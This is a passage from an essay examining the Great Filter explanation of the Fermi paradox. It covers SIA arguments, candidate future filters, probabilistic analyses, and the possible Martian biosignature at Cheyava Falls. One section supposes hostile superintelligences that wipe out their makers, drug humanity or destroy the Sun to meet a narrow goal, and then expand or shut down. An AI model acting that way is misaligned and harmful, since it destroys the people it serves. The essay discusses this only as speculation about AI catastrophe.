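In a different reply, Shulman and Bostrom agreed that SIA at first appears to favor a filter ahead, even for someone who initially gives it a probability of only 0.1 percent, but they pointed out that this assumes the old, empty galaxy we see is real. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilization could run so many that simulated people with our experiences would vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. SIA favors hypotheses on which more people like us exist, so it turns even a small initial suspicion that we live in a simulation into near certainty.

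Someone has to run the simulations, so SIA now favors hypotheses in which some civilizations get past our stage and gain control of a large share of the universe's resources. This is nearly the opposite of Grace's conclusion.

The reply is effective against anyone who accepts Grace's argument because they accept all of SIA's implications. It is less useful to someone looking for reassurance. If we are in a simulation, its owners may stop it before we expand into space, and anyone who rejects the simulation hypothesis, for instance because they are certain that simulated brains could not be conscious, still faces Grace's argument. Rejecting SIA avoids both conclusions, and Bostrom's essay depends on readers doing so.

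### Whether AI could be the filter

Grace and Hanson also argued in 2010 that one much-discussed danger, the destruction of a civilization by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than its makers), could not be the filter. If the AI then put everything within reach to its own uses, the civilization's star would still have produced something that spreads visibly through space.

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argued that creating an AI that transforms our part of the universe would mean passing the entire filter. If such an AI lies in our future, we must be roughly the first civilization in the observable past to reach this position, because any earlier one would have led to the same result and our part of the universe would already look different. All of the filter would then be behind us. So the more of the filter we believe is ahead, the less we should expect such an AI,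 and the self-indication assumption (SIA) strengthens this conclusion. Grace added that we are also "less likely to horribly colonize" space.

Gregory Lewis's *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter* (2015) argues for the claim in its title without relying on the self-indication assumption (SIA). If civilizations like ours were common and AI usually destroyed them, we should see the AIs spreading, or they should already have reached us. The views that the filter is ahead and that expanding AI is the main existential risk therefore count against each other.

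This does not make AI safe. Lewis noted that intelligence might arise on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving the invention of superintelligence. AI would then be a terrible danger, but the rarity of intelligence would explain the silence. An earlier version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, drew a comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who agreed that hostile AI makes the silence harder to explain. Another commenter found no writer who had seriously argued the opposite. But the idea has persisted, and Bailey (2023) put the question to the intelligence community in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*

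The objection that AI is a poor candidate for the filter applies at most partly to Bostrom's essay. He lists hostile superintelligence among the existential risks, but he also warns that not every such risk could be the filter, and he never names AI as the one that is. Still, his test as worded considers only how many civilizations a disaster destroys, and a hostile AI might pass it. His definition of the filter implies a second condition, that the disaster leaves behind nothing that expands. A superintelligence would find that condition hard to meet on his own account of colonization, because he thought the most likely colonists were AI-controlled probes.

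The best reply is that some AI catastrophes might leave nothing that expands into space. An AI could help someone design a plague and then stop working when nobody is left to run the power stations. Commenters on Lewis's post imagined a superintelligence with a limited goal, such as keeping everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might drug everybody, destroy the Sun to complete its task, and shut itself down.

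Others answered that such an AI might well send out probes anyway, to make sure that nothing could undo its work. Even if most did not, a few exceptions would be enough to undermine the explanation, as with the suggestion that civilizations prefer to stay at home. AI could be the filter only if, for some common reason, it were nearly always capable of ending a civilization but almost never able or inclined to outlast it. That is possible, but it is a much narrower danger than the one in Bostrom's list.

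Another reply in the same comments is that AIs might expand at almost the speed of light. We would then see nothing until they arrived, so an empty sky would not rule them out. But if many civilizations had started such expansions, most planets would have been taken over long ago, and a civilization that arose as late as ours on an untouched planet would be a rare exception.

A late filter could also involve AI that civilizations fail to build. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that the hard step may be moving from industry on one planet to AI-run industry that extends itself through space. This avoids Lewis's objection, since there would be no expanding AI to see, but it still requires an explanation of why almost no civilization makes the move.

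Hanson excluded expanding AI and fast-spreading nanotechnology, which left slow-spreading nanotechnology, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. None of these would necessarily leave a visible mark on the galaxy, but they still have to meet Bostrom's original test of stopping virtually every civilization.

### Depopulation

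*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes a filter that was not on Hanson's list, in which intelligent species stop having enough children to replace themselves. On Earth, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan projects that if the rate continues to fall and settles at 1.35, the population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to 10 million by 2549 and reach 10,000 around 3000. At 0.6 births per woman, it would reach 10,000 by 2434.

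Dougan expects the same to happen elsewhere because advanced species probably share the four conditions that lead to it: they have no predators, their technology keeps infants alive, they can control reproduction, and they become comfortable enough to prefer other things to raising children. The proposal has a clear advantage over hostile AI as an explanation, because a species that dies out quietly leaves nothing to see. It also gives the extinctions a common cause, so they would not have to be many independent accidents.

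The projection applies one average birth rate to everybody, but differences between groups matter more the longer it runs. Commenters on *SIA won't doom you* and on *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* pointed to the Amish and other communities with large families. If such a group keeps most of its children, its share of the population grows. A group of one million that doubled every 50 years would pass one billion in 500 years, about when Dougan projects that humanity will have fallen to 10 million. For depopulation to be the filter, every such group on nearly every inhabited planet would have to stop having large families or fail to pass on the habit.

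The decline would also be slow. Even on Dougan's main projection, humanity has centuries with a large, technologically advanced population. Bostrom thought that people might build self-replicating probes within such a period, and the probes would not need people after launch.

Dougan answers that machines will never be conscious and will stop operating once nobody needs them. He treats the absence of machines colonizing the galaxy as evidence that machines do not become conscious. But a probe needs only to travel, mine and copy itself, none of which requires consciousness, and it will keep doing so unless its designers program it to stop. Depopulation may be a serious problem for humanity, but it fails the essay's test because it gives civilizations too much time and too many chances to produce an exception.

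### Nuclear war

*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026), a paper that Keith Cowing presented on the website Astrobiology in November, uses scenarios to estimate how nuclear risk shortens the lives of technological civilizations. It suggests that self-destruction after industrialization may partly explain the Fermi paradox. That limited claim is reasonable, since nuclear war could make civilizations rarer, but Bostrom argues in his essay that a Great Filter ahead of us would have to destroy nearly all advanced civilizations.

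The share of civilizations that can go on to expand depends on how many reach our stage. In Hanson's example, where one star system in 10¹⁰ produces a civilization at our stage, no more than about one in 10¹² of those civilizations can expand. For war alone to stop the rest, a war that permanently ended civilization would need a 24 percent chance of happening each year if civilizations typically took a century to get from nuclear weapons to interstellar probes. If they took a thousand years, the annual chance would need to be 2.7 percent.

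The second figure is not absurd for a single dangerous period on Earth, if one counts every kind of nuclear war. But it is very high for wars from which nobody recovers, and it would have to apply to nearly all species, however peaceful or well organized.

The main difficulty is that civilizations may recover after they collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilizations that collapse and rebuild, and measures the share of time each is active. The chance that two of them can see each other at a given moment is the product of their shares, so if each is active a tenth of the time, the chance is 1 in 100. A galaxy full of such civilizations could be almost silent. This is a good explanation of why we hear no signals, but a weak one of why nobody has arrived, because a civilization that rebuilds gets another chance to launch probes, which would keep spreading after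 the next collapse.

Hanson doubted that the disasters on his list would destroy all advanced life on Earth. Even if humans died out, he thought other primates or mammals might evolve intelligence again. He also expected refuges to protect people from most of these disasters, including nuclear war. If refuges work for humans, they would presumably have worked for some other civilizations.

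## Statistical tests and the evidence from Mars, 2015 to 2026

Bostrom argued that independent life on Mars would make a filter ahead of us more likely. In 2015 Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested whether this follows from probability theory. It did under two of the three sets of starting assumptions they tried, but the third gave the opposite result.

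### Three sets of priors

Verendel and Häggström divided the path to a visible civilization into three steps, each with its own probability. A planet that could support life produces simple life, such as amoebas, with probability *r*. Simple life leads to a civilization like ours with probability *s*, and that civilization becomes visible across the observable universe with probability *q*. With *N* suitable planets, perhaps 10²², the expected number of visible civilizations is *N* × *r* × *s* × *q*. We have seen none, which suggests that this number is at most about 1.

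Since nobody knows the three chances, Verendel and Häggström gave them prior probability distributions and updated these on the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. They then asked whether discovering life elsewhere would raise or lower the expected value of *q*, meaning the average of *q*'s possible values weighted by their probabilities.

- **Uniform:** each chance is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others.
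- **Log-uniform:** each chance is equally likely to fall in any power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, again independently. This takes very small chances seriously. If life needs a long RNA molecule to assemble by accident, *r* could be below 10⁻⁵⁰, which the uniform prior practically rules out.
- **Correlated:** all three chances have the same value, which is log-uniform.

Their paper plots the results as curves. For 10²² planets, the expected values of *q* are:

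| Prior | Silence alone | Simple life found elsewhere | Civilization like ours found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.8% | 2.0% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Correlated | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The two independent priors support Bostrom. The silence means that at least one of the three chances is tiny, and finding simple life makes *r* less likely to be the tiny one. But it could still be *s*, so the expected *q* falls only by about half or a sixth, depending on the prior. Finding a civilization like ours would lower the expected *q* far more, because *q* would then be almost the only candidate for the tiny chance. It hardly matters whether the microbes are alive or extinct. With the uniform prior, the expected *q* is 2.03 percent if they are extinct and 1.99 percent if they are alive.

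With the correlated prior, finding simple life is good news, because evidence that *r* is larger is also evidence that *q* is larger. The expected *q* rises about 120-fold but remains very small. If three equal chances multiply to no more than 10⁻²², each can be at most about one in 20 million.

Verendel and Häggström suggest that some universes might favor complexity of every kind while others are generally sterile. But they call their correlated prior "a bit too extreme", which seems right, because it implies that the chemistry of the first cells perfectly predicts whether civilizations survive nuclear weapons. They also show that the reversal holds when a little of the uniform prior is mixed in, so it doesn't require complete certainty that the chances are equal.

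A link between the two biological chances, *r* and *s*, is easier to believe, and it would strengthen Bostrom's case. If *r* and *s* are equal but *q* is independent of them, finding microbes elsewhere would be evidence that intelligence evolves easily too. With log-uniform priors, the discovery would lower the expected *q* from 0.4 percent to about one in 10 trillion. Setting *r* equal to *s* is also an extreme assumption, but it shows that correlation can either strengthen or weaken Bostrom's case.

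Like Bostrom, Verendel and Häggström did not count our own existence as evidence, though they considered the question unsettled. Before any probe reaches Mars, anyone who does count it, as the self-indication assumption requires, is already in roughly the position described by the table's last column.

### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

Bostrom assumed that the silence needs an explanation. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2018 that much of the surprise at it comes from treating guesses as known values.

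Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilization, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the probability is 21 percent. The average is still 100 because some combinations of factors produce very many civilizations, but a few low factors are enough to leave the galaxy empty.

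Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate how many detectable civilizations our galaxy contains. The equation multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long civilizations last. The share of suitable planets on which life begins is by far the most uncertain factor. They centered their estimate of the rate at which life originates on one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten in either direction.

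Before accounting for the silence, their model gives an average of 27 million civilizations in the galaxy and a 52 percent chance that ours is the only one. The silence raises that chance to between 53 and 99.6 percent. It also raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 percent to between 39 and 85 percent. The low figures use only a failure to find signals from 1,000 stars, while the high ones use the absence of interstellar settlement in our part of the galaxy, which is much stronger evidence if settlement is feasible.

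This update mostly lowers the estimated probability that life originates, because that is the most uncertain factor. In the version with the strongest evidence, the median share of suitable planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about our survival.

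Sandberg and colleagues' argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes from an empty sky that humanity is doomed. It doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about Mars, which is about how our estimates would change if we learned that life starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could change if uncertainty about the past steps fell below seven powers of ten. Discovering life that arose independently on Mars might reduce it that far, because it would remove most of the uncertainty about life's origin, and their main model gives the evolution of intelligence a range of only three powers of ten.

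The paradox would then return, because if life begins on nearly every suitable planet and the other factors have their median values, the model gives about 3,000 detectable civilizations in our galaxy today. We would need a new explanation for why we see none. One remaining possibility is that civilizations are short-lived.

Finding microbes on Mars might not show where the Great Filter lies, though. Life on Earth seems to have begun with RNA performing most of its functions, and later acquired the system that translates genes into proteins. Sandberg and colleagues think that this later step could also be extremely improbable, and that complex life may require it. If Martian microbes never developed this system, a large filter could still lie just after the origin of life.

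### If no past step was hard

Mills and colleagues doubt that any past step was hard. They released their paper as a preprint in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it on February 14, 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*. Their argument further weakens the case for treating uniqueness and a long delay as signs of an improbable step, as Bostrom does.

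A step may look unique because the other examples died out. Plants and algae photosynthesize with structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a single event, but the amoeba *Paulinella* independently acquired similar structures about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species are known in that genus. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, paleontologists would almost certainly not have recognized them as a second case.

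Delays can have an environmental cause. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that for only about the last 9 percent of its history. Open fires need about 88 percent of today's oxygen level. Humans therefore could not have appeared much earlier, even if intelligence evolves easily.

The evidence is weaker for other steps. Oxygen cannot explain when life or oxygen-producing photosynthesis began, because both came before oxygen was abundant. Researchers still disagree about whether low oxygen held back the first animals. Mills and colleagues also acknowledge that the environmental changes may themselves have been improbable.

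Hanson inferred the Great Filter from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, and hard steps in the past are only one place it could lie. Contrary to what they write, then, the filter doesn't depend on the hard-steps model, and it could exist even if they are right that the past steps were easy. If each of the five steps they examine had an even chance of happening, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, which would account for about 1.5 of the filter's 22 powers of ten.

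Hanson made a similar point in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. Without hard steps, the filter would have to include a very large step that a planet either passes or fails for good. That step could still be behind us, and Mills and colleagues mention a planet's mass, composition and distance from its star as conditions that might decide the outcome at the start. But they predict that, without hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson concluded that the large step would then have to be ahead of us, unless visible expansion is impossible.

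He also objected that environmental delays would make it a coincidence that the average gap between the five candidate steps, 0.84 billion years, is close to the roughly one billion years Earth has left before it becomes uninhabitable. The hard-steps model predicts that these intervals should be similar.

So if the past steps were easy, there would still be a filter, but it would lie ahead of us. Mills and colleagues can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the silence is puzzling, and the absence of colonists is harder to dismiss in this way than the lack of radio signals.

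### Would alien technology be good news?

Finding alien life less advanced than us would be bad news according to Bostrom's argument, but it is less clear what finding a more advanced civilization would mean.

*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, by Jacob Haqq-Misra and two colleagues, considers what future space telescopes could show. If a telescope examined about 60 suitable planets and found life on none, we could be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of such planets have life. If all 60 had life but none had visible technology, the same limit would apply to technology, and the three researchers would take this as a sign that the filter may be ahead. It would be a weak sign, because a limit of 5 percent establishes little more than one of Hanson's 22 powers of ten.

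They would celebrate if technology turned out to be common, because many other civilizations would then have learned to use large amounts of energy without destroying themselves. The filter would either be behind us or not exist.

Hanson disagreed with that kind of optimism in 2021. The journalist Dylan Matthews had written that alien probes visiting Earth, however unlikely, would be a hopeful sign, since at least one civilization would have got well past our stage. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* that such aliens would leave the size of the whole filter unchanged, because we would still see no civilization large enough to be visible across space. They would show that less of the filter lies below their level, so more must lie above it. He added that visiting aliens might even be here to stop us from expanding.

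Hanson counts a civilization as having passed the filter only if it expands on a large, visible scale. Haqq-Misra and colleagues require instead that it last, and they accept that settling the galaxy may be impossible for everyone.

Both can be right if *q* is the chance that a civilization survives multiplied by the chance that a surviving civilization expands. Finding many old civilizations that had stayed at home would raise our estimate of the first chance and lower our estimate of the second. That should please someone who mainly fears extinction, but not someone who hopes that humanity will fill the galaxy.

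Hanson's title is too sweeping even on his own assumptions. Nobody expected to find a huge civilization on Mars, so finding the planet sterile would not change our estimate of the filter's total size. It would make an early filter slightly more likely, which is the good news Bostrom hoped for.

### A spotted rock in Jezero Crater

As of December 2026, no one has found life on Mars. The strongest candidate evidence comes from Cheyava Falls, a reddish rock about a meter long that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in July 2024. It lies in a valley where a river once flowed into Jezero Crater.

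*Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes mudstone that contains organic carbon and two kinds of small markings. The team calls the dark specks, which are 0.1 to 0.2 millimeters across, "poppy seeds" and the larger rings with pale centers "leopard spots". The specks and rings probably contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and the pale centers probably contain greigite, an iron sulfide.

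These minerals seem to have formed when organic matter in the mud gave electrons to iron and sulfur. On Earth, some microbes get their energy from such reactions and leave the same minerals behind. The rocks with the strongest signs of organic matter also contain the most of these minerals and have lost the most rusty color, which suggests that the organic matter took part in the reactions.

Hurowitz and colleagues first tried to explain the markings without life. The iron is easier to explain because many organic compounds can react with rust at 10 to 80 °C, although nobody knows whether this rock contains the right ones. The sulfur is harder to explain because, without microbes, organic matter converts sulfate to sulfide extremely slowly below about 150 to 200 °C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Sulfide could have seeped in from a volcanic source, but the rover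 had found no such source on its route.

The team calls the markings "potential biosignatures", meaning that they might be biological but that more data is needed to decide. Katie Stack Morgan, the mission's project scientist, said in JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) that explanations without life were less likely but that "we cannot rule them out". Smithsonian magazine's *NASA Discovers Clearest Sign Yet of Ancient Life on Mars* quotes NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, as saying that the scientists "can't find another explanation", although their paper discusses several.

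Evidence like this should only slightly change the views of a reader of Bostrom's essay. Suppose, for illustration, that the markings are three times as likely if Mars produced its own life as they would be if it did not. In the earlier example with equal priors, the probability of a filter ahead would rise from 33 to 40 percent.

Hurowitz and colleagues think the best way to settle the question is to study the rock on Earth. Perseverance drilled a core from it, called Sapphire Canyon, one of 27 it had collected by September 2025. But nobody has an approved plan to fetch the cores. *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) gives the last estimate for NASA and the European Space Agency's planned mission, which would have cost about $11 billion and returned the samples in 2040. The Trump administration proposed canceling the mission, and Congress ended support for it in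 January 2026, according to *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026).

In January 2027, NASA will start a new study of how to return Perseverance's samples. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith 2026) reports that the agency wants recommendations by the end of that year. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and bring material back in 2031, so the first rocks to reach Earth from a Mars mission will probably not include Sapphire Canyon. Japan's MMX mission is already on its way (Live Science, *World's first round-trip mission to Mars has launched*), but it will collect material from Mars's largest moon, not the planet.

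### Life carried between planets

Proof that microbes made the leopard spots would not be enough for Bostrom's argument. Impacts have blasted rocks off Mars that later landed on Earth, and microbes could have traveled inside such rocks in either direction. If life on both planets has a common origin, we would still know of only one origin of life and would have learned little about how easily it starts.

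The possibility of such travel weakens the evidence even if nobody knows whether it happened. Suppose, in the example with equal priors, that Mars also had a 25 percent chance of receiving life from Earth, regardless of where the filter is. Finding microbes of unknown origin would then raise the probability of a filter ahead to only 42 percent, instead of 50, because the filter could still be at the origin of life.

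The same problem affects searches beyond the solar system. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* notes that life throughout a galaxy full of inhabited planets could have come from just one of them. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much the spread of life between planets would change their results and found only a modest effect.

A discovery on Mars could still be bad news even if life there shared an origin with life on Earth. If microbes from Earth had reached Mars and evolved into complex cells there, that step would have happened twice, which would make it a poor candidate for the filter.

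The clearest evidence of an independent origin would be a different genetic system. Life on Earth stores its genes in DNA or RNA and reads them three letters at a time, using nearly the same code everywhere. Chemists have made genetic molecules with other letters and other backbones, so life elsewhere might use a different molecule. Martian organisms with a different molecule or an unrelated code would probably have begun separately, while the same molecule and the same code would be strong evidence of common ancestry. Proteins built from mirror-image versions of our amino acids would also suggest a separate origin, but amino acids of the same handedness would be only weak evidence of common ancestry, since two independent origins could match by chance.

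Cheyava Falls is unlikely to provide this kind of evidence. DNA does not last for billions of years, and the rover's instruments detected organic carbon but did not identify its compounds. Laboratories on Earth might find traces of life in the Sapphire Canyon core but be unable to tell whether that life was related to ours. Living microbes, if any survive beneath the Martian surface, would be much easier to test.
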